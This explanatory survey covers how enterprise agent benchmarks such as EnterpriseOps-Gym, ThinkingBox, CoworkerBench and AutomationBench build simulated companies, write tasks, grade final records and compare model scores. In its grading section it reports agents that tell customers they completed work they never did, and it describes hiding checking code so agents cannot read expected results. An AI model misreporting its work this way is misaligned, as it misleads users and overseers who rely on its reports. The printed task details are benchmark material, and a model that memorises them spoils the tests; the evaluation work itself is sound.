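# Enterprise agent benchmarks and why success falls over multi-step workflows

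## Simulated companies and the tasks agents are given in them

Enterprise agent benchmarks test whether an AI model can do office work on its own. Researchers build a simulated company with its own email, calendars, customer records and service tickets. They give a language model a job that takes several dependent actions, then inspect the company's records once the model signals that it has finished. Models tend to meet most of a job's individual requirements but complete far fewer whole jobs. In *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis' independent run of one such benchmark, the leading model as of July 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which met 79% of the individual requirements but completed only 51% of the tasks. Researchers explain the gap in three ways: small errors multiply over a long job, agents lack a proper plan and overlook company rules, or strict scoring and faulty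 tasks exaggerate the failure. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how researchers make the tests.

### A support case and two failed checks

*EnterpriseOps-Gym*, a 2026 paper by Malay, Nayak and colleagues at the business-software maker ServiceNow, describes a job in the customer-service department of a simulated company. A user asks the model to look at support case CS-0000644, which concerns Windows Server 2022. If no article from the company's knowledge base is attached to the case, the model should attach the right one, and it should then email the customer a proposed solution.

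The model works here as an agent, that is, a language model that acts in software by calling tools, in a loop, until it declares the job done. A tool call is a line of text with the name of an operation and its parameters. A program known as the harness carries out the call in the simulated application and returns the result to the model. Each call counts as one step. The agent made these four:

| Tool call | Purpose |
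|---|---|
| `search_cases(number="CS-0000644")` | Find the case record, which has the internal number 644 |
| `find_case_knowledge_linkages(case_id=644)` | See whether the case already has an article |
| `retrieve_knowledge(product_id=1, state="published")` | Search for published articles about the product |
| `link_case_knowledge(..., used_as="resolution")` | Attach the article, with the label "resolution" |

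Along with the request, the agent had received a policy, a set of business rules that limit how it may do the job. Under one rule, the agent must label an attached article "suggested" if an automated search found it, "resolution" if it helped resolve the case, and "applied" otherwise. The agent had found its article by automated search, so the correct label was "suggested".

The email failed for a different reason. The request does not contain the customer's email address, so the agent had to take the contact number from the case record, look up that contact with a second tool, and use a third to find the matching user record, which contains the address. It never did this and did not send the email. It also could not ask the user for the address, because the benchmark's customer-service policy forbids the agent to ask for information or confirmation.

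After the run, a program examined the state, meaning the records then held in the simulated applications. Each pass-or-fail test of a run is called a check, and two checks failed here. The first was a database query that counted attachments linking case 644 to article 1 under the label "suggested". The second counted solution proposals about the same case and article sent to the customer's contact, Robyn Jacobs. Both counts were zero. Under strict scoring, a task passes only if every check passes, so either failure alone would have failed the task. An agent's end-to-end success rate is the share of whole tasks it passes in this way.

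The agent's three lookups were sound, and its fourth call was wrong in a single parameter. That error is slightly less clear-cut than it looks, because the full policy, which runs to about two pages, also applies the label "resolution" to an article "found to be useful to resolve the case". An agent about to propose the article to the customer as the solution could reasonably choose the label on that basis. Malay and colleagues do not report that the agent reasoned this way, but the case shows that one sentence in a long document can determine whether a call is correct.

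### What the builders simulate

EnterpriseOps-Gym has 512 tools backed by 164 database tables. They cover seven domains: customer service, human resources, IT service management, email, calendar, workplace chat and file storage. An eighth group of "hybrid" tasks combines these domains. Each table has an average of 1.7 references to other tables, which is why the address in the support case took two lookups to find. An average task involves about 25 tables and 3,400 rows of data. Engineers and subject experts modelled the tables on the public documentation of real products and filled them with invented records as the company's starting data. Task authors then added tables and records as their scenarios required.

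In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) simulate 47 web applications in code. Their company, Zapier, sells software that connects such applications to each other. The simulation copies the structure of the real programming interfaces, including required fields, results split across several pages and the usual error messages, but it omits logins.

Live systems are poor places to test agents because a mistaken email would reach a real customer, many actions would be hard to undo, and the records would contain confidential data. An equally strong reason to use simulations is that they make results easier to measure. Malay and colleagues start every run from a fresh copy of the database, so that nothing left over from an earlier run affects the next, and they can query the final state exactly.

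*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) also simulates the agent's colleagues. Language models play these colleagues, 482 of them across 100 tasks, each with a role, a level of authority and goals. The agent works in a company for one simulated day, typically eight hours, in one of 60 occupations. It starts with a job title, a name, an email address and standing material such as the firm's handbook, but no assigned task. Its work is either waiting in its inbox or arrives from colleagues during the day. In one scenario, the agent is programming director at a television station, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. The agent must rebuild the listings and inform everyone concerned, but it may not offer the affected advertiser a new slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing.

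Barres et al. control when simulated colleagues act, because runs would be hard to compare if the colleagues improvised freely. A colleague gets a turn only when something the agent sent or changed reaches it, or when the task's script calls on it. Colleagues cannot trigger one another's turns. The clock is also simulated and advances 30 seconds for each turn of the agent's model, so slow and fast models face the same deadlines. After the run, a program checks whether every scripted event happened as written and voids the run if any did not.

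Barres and colleagues reran 30 tasks with two other models playing the simulated coworkers and found no significant change in the success rate of any of three agents. With so few tasks, though, the margin of error was between 6.5 and 13.6 points either way. Professionals who worked through some of the same days rated their realism at 3.8 out of 5 on average. They complained that the simulated coworkers were terser and more formal than real ones, and that the rules of hierarchy were stricter than at their own workplaces.

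A simulated company's records also have to be consistent, or a task may have no right answer. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) achieves this by generating the company's history before its documents. Its program creates employees, projects and six months of dated events, derives from these what each employee owes to whom, and then produces the mail, chat and files in which an agent could find that out. In the paper's worked example, a laboratory has finished three training runs of a machine-learning model and has a rule that runs are comparable only if they used the same data. Run B has the best result but used more data, so the correct decision is to promote Run A, which code can compute from the records. The agent has to discover in an employee's workspace, without being given the question, that someone is waiting for a decision, so it can fail by never finding the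 task.

### Calling tools and operating a screen

The agent in the support case received and returned text, while computer-use agents receive screenshots and return clicks and keystrokes. Attaching an article could take a computer-use agent more steps: opening the case, finding the right panel, searching for the article, choosing a label from a menu and saving. Tasks in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents in real business web software, take more than 100 interactions on average, compared with about nine tool calls for a human-made solution in EnterpriseOps-Gym. A task's horizon, meaning the number of steps it needs, is therefore comparable only between agents that use the same kind of interface.

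Shepard and Salimans see a trade-off here: an agent that operates a screen can reach more software but needs much more computing. In *EntWorld* (2026), such an agent also has to deal with business applications that show far more elements on a screen than consumer software does. *LegacyWorld* (2026) consists of 28 workflows in older-style Windows programs, including software for managing dental practices. An agent that stops partway through one of these workflows can leave an invalid record behind, so the evaluation covers the damage from failed runs as well as the number of successes.

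Having to work through a screen now looks less likely to be the main reason such agents fail, although earlier evidence pointed to it. In 2025 Song and colleagues tested agents on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. According to the summary in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), agents with access to programming interfaces did better than agents that could only browse, and agents with both did best. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026) later compared the two interfaces on tasks from four competitions, using the same model, inputs and software operations for each. They scored within four points of each other, and the screen scored higher in two of the four competitions. It is uncertain how well this result carries over to crowded business screens.

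### How authors construct a task

Malay and colleagues had people write the tasks, assembling more than 160 contributors through Turing, a data-annotation firm. The contributors worked for about four months, at a cost of roughly $100 per task. For each task, a contributor invents a scenario, adapts the database to it, and writes a plan that justifies each action from the request and the policy. The contributor then carries out the plan by hand in the simulated company and writes the checks. This run is the task's reference solution. It shows that the task can be completed, and its number of steps gives the task's length. Reference solutions average 9.15 steps overall, from 6.2 in email to 12.1 in customer service, and the longest, in human resources, takes 34. Tasks have an average of 5.3 checks and a maximum of 44.

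Authors had to give every task a single correct final state, but an agent may reach that state by a different path from the reference solution. In the support case, the agent could have looked up the customer's address before or after attaching the article, but it had to find the address before sending the email. Dependencies like this make a series of actions a workflow.

Models can write tasks with less human effort. Shepard and Salimans started from workflows that Zapier's customers had sent in with negative feedback on its agent service, and used three models to turn them into more than 1,200 tasks. They keep at least half of the tasks private, for evaluation only. They acknowledge that nobody could review all the tasks by hand in a reasonable time. To test whether the tasks were solvable, they prepared hint sheets that name the operations to call but not the values to enter. With the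 hints, even small models scored around 80 to 100%, which is good evidence that most of the tasks, though not necessarily all, can be solved. Barres and colleagues also had models generate their tasks, but they tested the checks too. A reference workday must pass every check, and about seven deliberately wrong workdays per task must each fail the checks written for them.

Much of the difficulty comes from information missing from the request. In one AutomationBench task, a Zoom meeting clashes with an event in Google Calendar. The agent must find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the lower-priority meeting as rescheduled, and post a summary with both identifiers in a Slack channel. AutomationBench also lists searching the inbox for emails that override the policy as a relevant operation, although the request does not mention email. A mistake in any one of these applications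 makes what the agent writes in the others wrong.

Artificial Analysis prints a task from EnterpriseOps-Gym that joins file storage to IT service management. The agent prepares a folder of four documents for outside auditors, gives them view-only access until a set date, deletes an obsolete report, and marks two incidents as resolved but not closed. Claude Opus 4.8 completed it with 12 tool calls in 4 turns, because a model can issue several calls at once. (Shepard and Salimans use the word "step" for such a turn, and allow 50 of them per run.)

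Thirty of the tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym are deliberately impossible. The agent may lack a necessary tool, the request may break a policy, or something the task needs may be unavailable, such as a user whose account is inactive. To pass, the agent must decline the task and make no unrequested changes to the state. Without such tasks, a benchmark would favour agents that attempt everything. Barres and colleagues instead test restraint within ordinary tasks. Of their checks, 28.6% concern something the agent must not do, such as making the advertiser that early offer.

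Benchmark designers must also decide how many tools to show the agent. In its standard setting, EnterpriseOps-Gym gives the agent only the tools the task needs, so the agent doesn't have to search for them, but it can also infer some of the required steps from the list. Malay and colleagues note that in one of their examples, the presence of a tool for updating a personnel case is a hint that the case needs updating. When they added up to 15 plausible but unnecessary tools, the completion rate of the model they tested barely changed.

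AutomationBench gives its agents only two tools. One searches the descriptions of about 500 operations by keyword and returns the five best matches, and the other executes a chosen operation. The success rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 9.6% to 12.8% when Shepard and Salimans replaced these with simpler tool descriptions, and to 14.3% when they supplied only the necessary tools. Finding the right tool is therefore the smaller part of the difficulty.

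### How builders set the difficulty

None of these benchmarks is a random sample of office work. Malay and colleagues required task writers to include minimum numbers of tools and checks, tested the drafts on GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models, and discarded trivial tasks. Shepard and Salimans made easy tasks harder by adding irrelevant records and wrong entries with similar names, moving key facts to places the agent would see only after the right tool call, and writing policies in which one rule overrides another. They also kept a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions to test the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, passed 97% of those workflows and 1.5% of the benchmark tasks.

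The tasks in CoworkerBench went through the most selection. Barres and colleagues had coding agents generate 3,354 tasks and tested up to four models on each: DeepSeek 4.1, OpenAI's Astra 6, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A program then screened the tasks for quality, variety and difficulty. The researchers reviewed the 510 that passed, revised the most promising and kept 100. At least one model had failed each of these at least once, and all four had failed 46 of them.

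Such a filter can lower a model's score by an amount that depends on how consistently the model fails the same tasks. Suppose a model always succeeds at 900 of 1,000 ordinary tasks and always fails the other 100. If the builder keeps only the failures, the model's score drops from 90% to zero, although neither the model nor the work has changed. If the model instead has a 90% chance of passing each task, the builder again keeps about 100 failures, but the model passes about 90 of them on a second attempt because the first failures were bad luck. Real collections fall between these two cases. CoworkerBench's filter is looser than the one in either example, since a single failure by the weakest of four models could keep a task in.

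A success rate of 50% is measured on tasks chosen because models available at the time had trouble with them, so it does not mean that agents can do half of office work. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are safer, but models used in the selection start at a disadvantage. Barres and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage. Three of the eleven models in their main evaluation, and the predecessor of a fourth, were used to select the tasks.

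The way tasks are selected also makes it harder to tell why agents fail. No agent can pass a broken task, so a filter that keeps tasks agents fail will also keep broken ones, unless reference solutions and reviewers catch them. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, where tasks had to meet thresholds for both tools and checks, long tasks probably have more checks than short ones, so a lower success rate on long tasks could come from their length or from the extra checks. If the easy tasks that builders discarded were mostly short, the remaining short tasks are unusually hard for their length, and success will seem to fall less steeply with length than it does in ordinary work.

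## How a benchmark checks whether the work was done

An agent ends a run by reporting what it did, and the report can be wrong. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes such a case at a travel company's support desk. A customer asks for a quiet room. The agent collects the booking reference, checks the reservation and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty. Someone who graded only the conversation would probably pass the run.

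ThinkingBox is Microsoft's system for running and grading agents in simulated businesses, and its benchmark has 507 tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how often a failed run looks finished. In 81% of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, the agent made at least one tool call that changes records and ended without an open question. In 67% of the failed runs, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. These signs are deliberately crude, and a careful reader of the transcripts would catch some of the failures, but a grader that relied on them would pass most of the failed runs.

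Successful tool calls are not much better evidence that the work was done. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on email and calendar tasks. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 99.7% of its tool calls without an error but passed only 33.5% of the tasks. A call can run without an error and still retrieve the wrong messages or do only part of the job.

### Inspecting the records

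Benchmarks therefore grade the state, and the simplest way to do so is to look up the records that the task should have changed. In simplified form, two checks for the quiet-room task look like this:

```
"Quiet room" in bookings["BKG-44935348"].special_requests
tickets["TCK-74016400"].status == "solved"
```

A third check requires the right resolution code on the support ticket. The same principle applies to the database queries in EnterpriseOps-Gym, such as the one that counted correctly labelled attachments in the support case.

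Queries like these catch missing work and wrong values, but only in the parts of the state their author thought to check. If the agent also cancelled another guest's booking, every check above would still pass. A change to the state that the task did not ask for is called a side effect. A query can also check too little of the task itself. Singh and colleagues point out that confirming that a folder exists does not show that the agent moved the right messages into it.

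A stricter method compares the whole database with a reference copy, which shows how every record should look after the job. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer service for shops and airlines, compares the final database with an annotated goal state, according to Wan in *APIFlow-Bench*, a newer benchmark from the software company Postman. ThinkingBox makes the comparison with a hash, a short code computed from the data that changes if any part of the data changes:

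```
hash(final_database) == hash(reference_database)
```

The hash shows only that two databases differ, so the program then lists the fields that disagree. Among the failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, 78% had a wrong value in some field, 25% lacked something the task required, and 43% contained something extra, such as a duplicate record or a change to an unrelated one. These categories overlap, so queries on named records would have caught some of the 43% through their other errors. Still, side effects are common enough to need a check.

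The drawback is that a reference copy allows only one final state, so Li and colleagues leave out tasks with several defensible resolutions and revise or drop a task if its policy supports conflicting outcomes. Free text is also a problem. If the agent could type the room request in its own words, "quiet room, far from the lifts" would produce a different hash from the reference wording, although a hotel clerk would treat the two alike. Builders have to exclude free-text fields from the comparison or give the agent a fixed set of values to choose from.

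Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, compare the state before a run with the state after it. Their benchmark has 224 tasks in copies of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. In one Box task, the agent finds two copies of a text file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. It must delete the misfiled copy, read the other, and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. The program copies every table just before and just after the run, and sorts the differences into added, deleted and updated records. The task's checks then apply to these differences. For the Box task, they amount to:

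```
deleted  files  where id = misfiled_copy                             expect 1
updated  files  where id = other_copy and tags has "Latin_America"   expect 1
```

Every difference must match one of the checks or lie in a field excluded from the comparison, such as the time of the last update. Any other difference sets the task's score to zero, even under partial credit, where the score is the share of checks passed. For example, an agent that passes eight of ten checks but also deletes an unrelated file scores zero.

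Because authors write conditions for individual fields, they can leave some fields unchecked. One calendar task asks for a telescope session on Saturday evening at a time when a colleague is free. A reference copy would have to fix the hour, so it could reject a session at another hour that also suits the colleague. A condition could check for the event and leave the hour open, but it would then also accept a session when the colleague is busy. The author has to weigh the risk of rejecting correct work against the risk of accepting incorrect work.

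Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench checks only the target state and misses changes to unrelated records. That seems inconsistent with its comparison of whole databases, in which an unrelated change would cause a mismatch. Agent-Diff's clearer advantage is that it allows chosen fields to vary. According to Li and colleagues, AppWorld, a 2024 simulation of apps and their users, already had tests that accepted alternative solutions while still detecting side effects, also called collateral damage.

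The choice of method can decide whether a run passes. Suppose that an agent handles the quiet-room request in one of these ways:

| What the agent did | Named records | Whole database | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Did the job, but also cancelled another guest's booking | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Did the job, but worded the room request differently | Depends on the condition | Fail | Depends on the condition |
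| Did the job, but first changed another guest's booking by mistake and then restored it exactly | Pass | Pass | Pass |

### Checking the calls

Only a log of the agent's calls would reveal the mistake in the last row. But comparing the log with the calls in the reference solution can reject correct work. Microsoft gives the example of a test that requires the agent to fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, modify the booking and update the ticket, in that order. An agent could complete the task correctly and still fail this test because it read the ticket first, skipped the profile, or repeated a lookup after a temporary fault. Pysklo and colleagues also note that a matching sequence doesn't guarantee that the intended change took place.

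However, some requirements concern what happens during the run. In CoworkerBench, the television programming director needs the sales manager's written agreement before offering the advertiser a new slot. Both messages exist at the end of the run whichever came first, so a check has to look at their order. An agent that looks up another customer's details may also break a privacy rule without changing any record.

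*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) handles such requirements with a separate contract for each of its 555 tasks. Banerjee, Lan and Cao work at Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer records. A contract can require certain calls, limit their parameters, set their order, state what the reply must contain and specify the final value of certain records. It can also forbid particular calls, parameters or changes. Each contract includes only the requirements that matter for its task, so only 164 prescribe an order and only 165 forbid something. A contract that prescribes an order can require an exact sequence or allow other calls in between.

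Banerjee and colleagues apply strict scoring to each contract and write it as a product, as Li and colleagues do for ThinkingBox:

Y = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Here each check c is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and Y is the result for the task.

A required call counts only if the tool carried it out, because a customer whose refund was rejected has not been refunded. A forbidden call counts as a violation even if the tool rejected it, because the agent still tried to do something it should not have done. A contract can also protect privacy by forbidding the agent to use another person's identifiers in any call.

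A benchmark that checks an agent's calls still needs to check the records. In one run that Banerjee and colleagues describe, the agent put a $15.50 purchase through twice. Its reply was satisfactory and it had made the required calls in the right order, so it passed those checks. But the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155, so the run failed the state check. Across the 16 systems they tested, 650 runs produced a satisfactory reply but failed the contract as a whole.

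Another reason to pair prohibitions with other requirements is that an agent can obey prohibitions by doing nothing. On the tasks that forbid something, the systems respected every prohibition in 91% of runs but fulfilled the whole contract in only 67%. An agent may also avoid a forbidden tool because the surrounding program never offered it, so Banerjee and colleagues check whether each forbidden tool was available to the agent.

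The contracts protect only the unrelated records that their author lists, which Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge is narrower than AppWorld's protection. Requiring particular calls also brings back some of the risk of rejecting correct work. Mismatches with the required calls were the most common reason for failure in all 16 systems. This category would include agents that reached the right result with an unexpected tool as well as agents that did the wrong thing.

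### Grading messages and answers

Checking the business records and the log of calls is not enough to determine whether a message has the right content. In the quiet-room task, the agent must also tell the customer that the request depends on availability, because a hotel cannot guarantee a quiet room. The agent can phrase this in many ways, so ThinkingBox uses another language model to answer only one yes-or-no question, whether the reply mentions that condition. The comparison of records must also succeed.

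Li and colleagues use such questions in only 30 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, where the records cannot show something essential, such as whether the agent kept a hotel's confidential classification to itself. In the other 477, the final message has no effect on the grade. An agent that claims work it never did would still fail, but one that correctly refunds an order and then tells the customer that no refund was possible would pass. Li and colleagues accept this because judging models are not fully consistent, so using one on every task would make the results less repeatable.

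EmailBench relies much more on a judging model. Of its 206 tasks, 43 have no programmed checks. The judging model receives the request, the final answer and a shortened log of the calls, and assesses broad qualities such as correctness, completeness and relevance. This is harder than answering a question about one sentence in one message, because the model has to reconstruct the whole job from an incomplete log. The judging model also ran on the same endpoint as one of the configurations under test, and Singh and colleagues did not measure whether this favoured that configuration.

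A pass in EmailBench also means less than a pass under strict scoring. Where a task has both programmed checks and a judge's rating, the overall score is the average of the two. The agent passes if it scores at least 0.5 and meets every check marked as critical. If no critical check fails, a run could therefore pass with full marks from the programmed checks and zero from the judge.

Other tasks require the agent to find information and might not change any record that matters. In APIFlow-Bench, the agent enters its answer in named fields, and a program compares each field by type, so 48210, 48,210 and $48,210 all count as the same number. Wan notes that searching the reply for the expected figure would reject a correct figure in an unexpected format and accept one that appears by coincidence.

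The program must also confirm that the agent fetched the figure. The simulated server returns a distinctive value on the correct path and different values on every decoy, and the grader traces the value in the agent's workspace back to the response it came from. In Wan's example, the user wants a measuring station's current reading and its reference code. An agent that fetches both but replies only that the reading is about 63.5 fails because it didn't deliver the full result.

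### Keeping runs separate

ThinkingBox, like EnterpriseOps-Gym, starts every run from fresh records. Otherwise, if an earlier attempt had already added the quiet-room request and closed the ticket, an agent that did nothing would leave the correct records behind. Microsoft's researchers ran each model on each task 20 times, and every attempt goes through the same procedure, even when several run in parallel:

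1. The program loads the task, including its starting records, tools and checks.
2. It starts new server processes for the simulated applications and fills them with the starting records.
3. The agent works on the request. Another language model plays the customer and supplies details such as the booking reference only when the agent asks.
4. When the conversation ends, the program collects the reply, the transcript, the tool calls and the changes to the records.
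5. It runs the checks on this evidence.
6. It shuts the servers down, even if the run broke off early.

The agent has no access to the functions that load the records, collect the changes and end the session. According to Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, which documents an adapted version of the system, the checking code and the customer's private details are also hidden from the agent. Otherwise, it could read the expected result from them. Pysklo and colleagues keep runs separate within a single database system by giving each run its own set of tables, which the program copies from a template and deletes after grading.

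The records also have to update as the agent works. EmailBench keeps its original mailbox fixed and logs the agent's actions separately, so an agent that moves a message and then searches for it to confirm the move may see the mailbox as it was at the start. This penalises agents for checking their own work, a sensible step that the agent in the quiet-room example failed to take.

The simulated customer is another possible source of error. If it invents a booking number, the agent may change the wrong record, and the check will count the mistake against the agent. ThinkingBox instructs its customer model never to invent names, numbers or dates. Li and colleagues had two other models audit 19,390 customer replies, and the audit flagged 6.3% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim that could matter. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags and found no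 problem in 60 replies that the audit had cleared, so the true rate may be lower. It probably also varies with the agent, since the audit flagged 1.7% of replies in runs with Claude Opus 5 and 23.9% in runs with GPT-5.2.

Benchmarks also differ in how they treat technical errors. Li and colleagues count a system error, such as a failed connection to the model, as a failed attempt. The version that Hugging Face documents reports such errors separately. Banerjee and colleagues exclude them from the success rate, although their main runs had none. An agent with an unreliable connection would score lower under Li and colleagues' rule than under the other two.

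### Testing the grader

A grader is itself a program and can contain mistakes. Before any model attempts a task in APIFlow-Bench, Wan tests its grader on artificial runs with known results:

| Artificial run | Required result | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty run, in which the agent did nothing | Fail | The grader passes untouched records |
| Reference solution | Pass | The grader rejects correct work |
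| Reference solution with the evidence for one check corrupted | That check fails | The check tests nothing |

The corrupted runs are necessary because the empty run and the reference solution can both give the expected results even when one check is broken. Suppose a programming error made the ticket check in the quiet-room task always pass. The empty run would still fail, because the booking lacks the request, and the reference solution would still pass. The tester would find the error only by taking the correct final records, reopening the ticket and seeing that the check still passes.

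Wan then has a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, attempt each subtask ten times, and keeps the subtask only if at least three attempts succeed. This guards against impossible subtasks, but less well against misconceived ones, because the same model helped generate them. APIFlow-Bench links subtasks into chains, so a program also replays the reference solution for the whole chain and confirms that it passes. If later subtasks depend on earlier ones, the program removes the last subtask and the earlier evidence, then confirms that the chain fails. An independent reviewer still found six ways to make a grader reject correct work or accept wrong work, and Wan fixed all six.

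CoworkerBench's deliberately wrong workdays serve much the same purpose as Wan's corrupted runs, with the advantage that they resemble mistakes an agent might make. Banerjee and colleagues run a reference solution from fresh records for every task. This shows that an agent can fulfil the contract, but not that the contract rejects bad work.

Artificial runs cannot show that the task author chose the right final state. In the support case from EnterpriseOps-Gym, a grader whose query checks for "suggested" would accept a reference solution with that label and pass all of Wan's tests, even if "resolution" were an equally good reading of the policy. To find such problems, Li and colleagues also read complete transcripts of agents attempting the tasks. They revise a task only when a transcript exposes a defect in the task or its grader, since a model's failure alone is not evidence that the task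 is broken.

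## The published benchmarks and their scores compared

The best agents complete about a third of the tasks on some current enterprise benchmarks and more than four-fifths on others. Most of that spread comes from differences between the tests, since the same model can do very well on one and fail nearly every task on another. Scores have also risen quickly since researchers published the first such benchmarks in 2024.

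### The first benchmarks, 2024 and 2025

The scores in this history date from the benchmarks' first years, and newer models have since replaced all the models behind them.

WorkBench (2024), by Styles and colleagues, was an early attempt to grade agents' office work by its results. Agents had 26 tools for workplace data such as emails and calendar entries, and the researchers generated 690 tasks from 69 templates. The tasks were short, at about two steps each according to Malay and colleagues' comparison of earlier benchmarks. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 43% of them.

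WorkArena (2024) tests whether agents can use a web browser to carry out 33 kinds of task in ServiceNow's business software, such as filling in a form or ordering an item from a catalogue. WorkArena++, also from 2024, has 682 tasks that combine several such operations and take 30 to 50 steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed roughly 43% of the WorkArena tasks but only a few percent of the longer ones, an early sign that agents do worse on whole jobs than on single operations.

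τ-bench (2024) added a conversation. A language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to get the details it needs from that customer while following a written policy. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the 165 tasks. TheAgentCompany, released at the end of 2024, simulates a small software firm, and its agents work through 175 tasks with a browser, a command line and code. The best agent completed 24% at release, and 30% in the version of *TheAgentCompany* published in 2025.

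The main benchmarks added in 2025 involve confidential or restricted data. CRMArena-Pro has 19 kinds of task in Salesforce's software for customer records, and tests whether agents protect confidential information. The best agent completed about 58% of the tasks when the request contained everything it needed, and about 35% when it had to obtain details over several turns of conversation. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the benchmark mainly grades whether an agent finds the right answer, and to a lesser extent whether it changes the records correctly. In *Can LLMs Help You at Work?*, Vishwakarma, Agarwal and colleagues introduced EnterpriseBench, which spreads a company's data across several sources and restricts who may see it. The best model completed 41.8% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which cover software engineering, human resources, finance and administration.

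Current models do much better on at least one of these tests. A Princeton University leaderboard lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 82.1% on a cleaned version of τ-bench's airline tasks. Part of the improvement since 2024 comes from cleaning the tasks, not from better models. On the same leaderboard, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro has 52.8% on the original airline tasks and 71.8% on the cleaned ones, so the cleaning raised its score by about 19 points.

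### The current field

Malay and colleagues designed EnterpriseOps-Gym partly in response to the limits of these earlier benchmarks. Several covered only one vendor's software, and none of the enterprise benchmarks in their comparison had more than 46 tools or 25 database tables, far fewer than EnterpriseOps-Gym has. Later benchmarks have given agents larger jobs. The newest, *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), makes each task a full working day in a simulated company.

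These are the best published scores for benchmarks of this newer group, with a separate row wherever an independent tester runs its own version:

| Benchmark | Simulated setting | Tasks | Scoring rule | Best score | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Eight business domains, one of them hybrid | 1,150 | Every check must pass | 37.4% | Claude Opus 4.5 | March 2026 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA | The same domains | 1,117 | Every check must pass | 51.1% | Claude Fable 5 | July 2026, still first in December |
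| AutomationBench, at launch | 47 web applications | Over 600, private | Every check must pass | 9.9% | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 |
| AutomationBench, latest | 47 web applications | 657, private | Every check must pass | At most 58% | Differs by department | December 2026 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 40 web applications | 657, private | Partial credit | 79.3% | Gemini 4 Neon | November 2026 |
| EmailBench | Email and calendar | 206 | At least half the marks, and every critical check | 33.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2026 |
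| CRM-Agent-Bench | Nine business domains | 555 | Every check must pass | 83.6% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | December 2026 |
| ORGWorld | Companies with nine business systems each | 56 workdays | Every duty done, no prohibited action | 69.6% | Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 |

Agents call tools in EnterpriseOps-Gym, AutomationBench, EmailBench and CRM-Agent-Bench. Scores from EntWorld and SaaS-Bench need a separate comparison, because their agents operate a screen.

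### EnterpriseOps-Gym since March

In the original evaluation, Malay and colleagues ran each model on every task three times and averaged the results. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks, 37.4%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 31.9% and GPT-5.2 at 31.8%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, completed 24.5%.

These averages cover domains of very different difficulty. The best score was around 52% in both email and file storage, but only 30.7% on the hybrid tasks that combine domains and 28.5% in IT service management. The mix of domains also affects the ranking. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, tied with Claude Opus 4.5 for first place in email at 51.9%, but completed only 16.8% of tasks overall.

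Artificial Analysis launched its own version of the benchmark in July 2026. It says it ran 1,117 tasks in its own harness, Stirrup. Claude Fable 5 led with 51%, nearly 14 points above the best score in the original paper. None of the models in the new headline results was in the original evaluation, so those results can't be used to separate the effect of better models from that of the new harness and the slightly different set of tasks.

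The best score has not changed since July. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5 still led Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* at 51.1%, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash at 50.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 50.1%. With 1,117 tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of these three means little. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were also tested, and neither overtook Claude Fable 5.

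A plateau near 50% could mean that current models share a weakness that newer releases haven't fixed, or that many of the remaining tasks are faulty or ambiguous, so even a very capable agent would fail them. The ranking alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. But the same tester's results on AutomationBench rose steeply over the same five months, so the progress of office agents probably hasn't stopped in general.

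Costs have fallen even where the top score has not risen. In March, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.4% at about $0.36 per task. In July, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 40% of tasks in the Artificial Analysis version at about one cent each, while the leader cost $0.93 per task. The harnesses differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but that difference is too small to explain a price about 36 times lower.

### AutomationBench and its two scoreboards

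Shepard and Salimans divide AutomationBench into six departments: sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Only the private tasks count towards the published scores. They contain kinds of difficulty that the public tasks lack, so training a model on the public set cannot prepare it for everything in the private set.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives a sales task as an example. The agent receives a request with the news that the company has closed the "Meridian Corp Platform Deal". It has to mark the deal as won, convert its value into dollars, look up Meridian's customer tier, and notify the right team. It works alone and cannot ask questions.

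Several records could mislead the agent. Three deals have similar names. The spreadsheet of exchange rates has an old rate of 1.10 dollars to the euro and a newer one of 1.30. At the newer rate, the €120,000 deal is worth $156,000. Another sheet lists the customer first as "Mid-Market" and later as "Enterprise". The rule for choosing the team is in an email and requires a second notice if the customer has an urgent support case. There is such a case, filed under Meridian's parent company.

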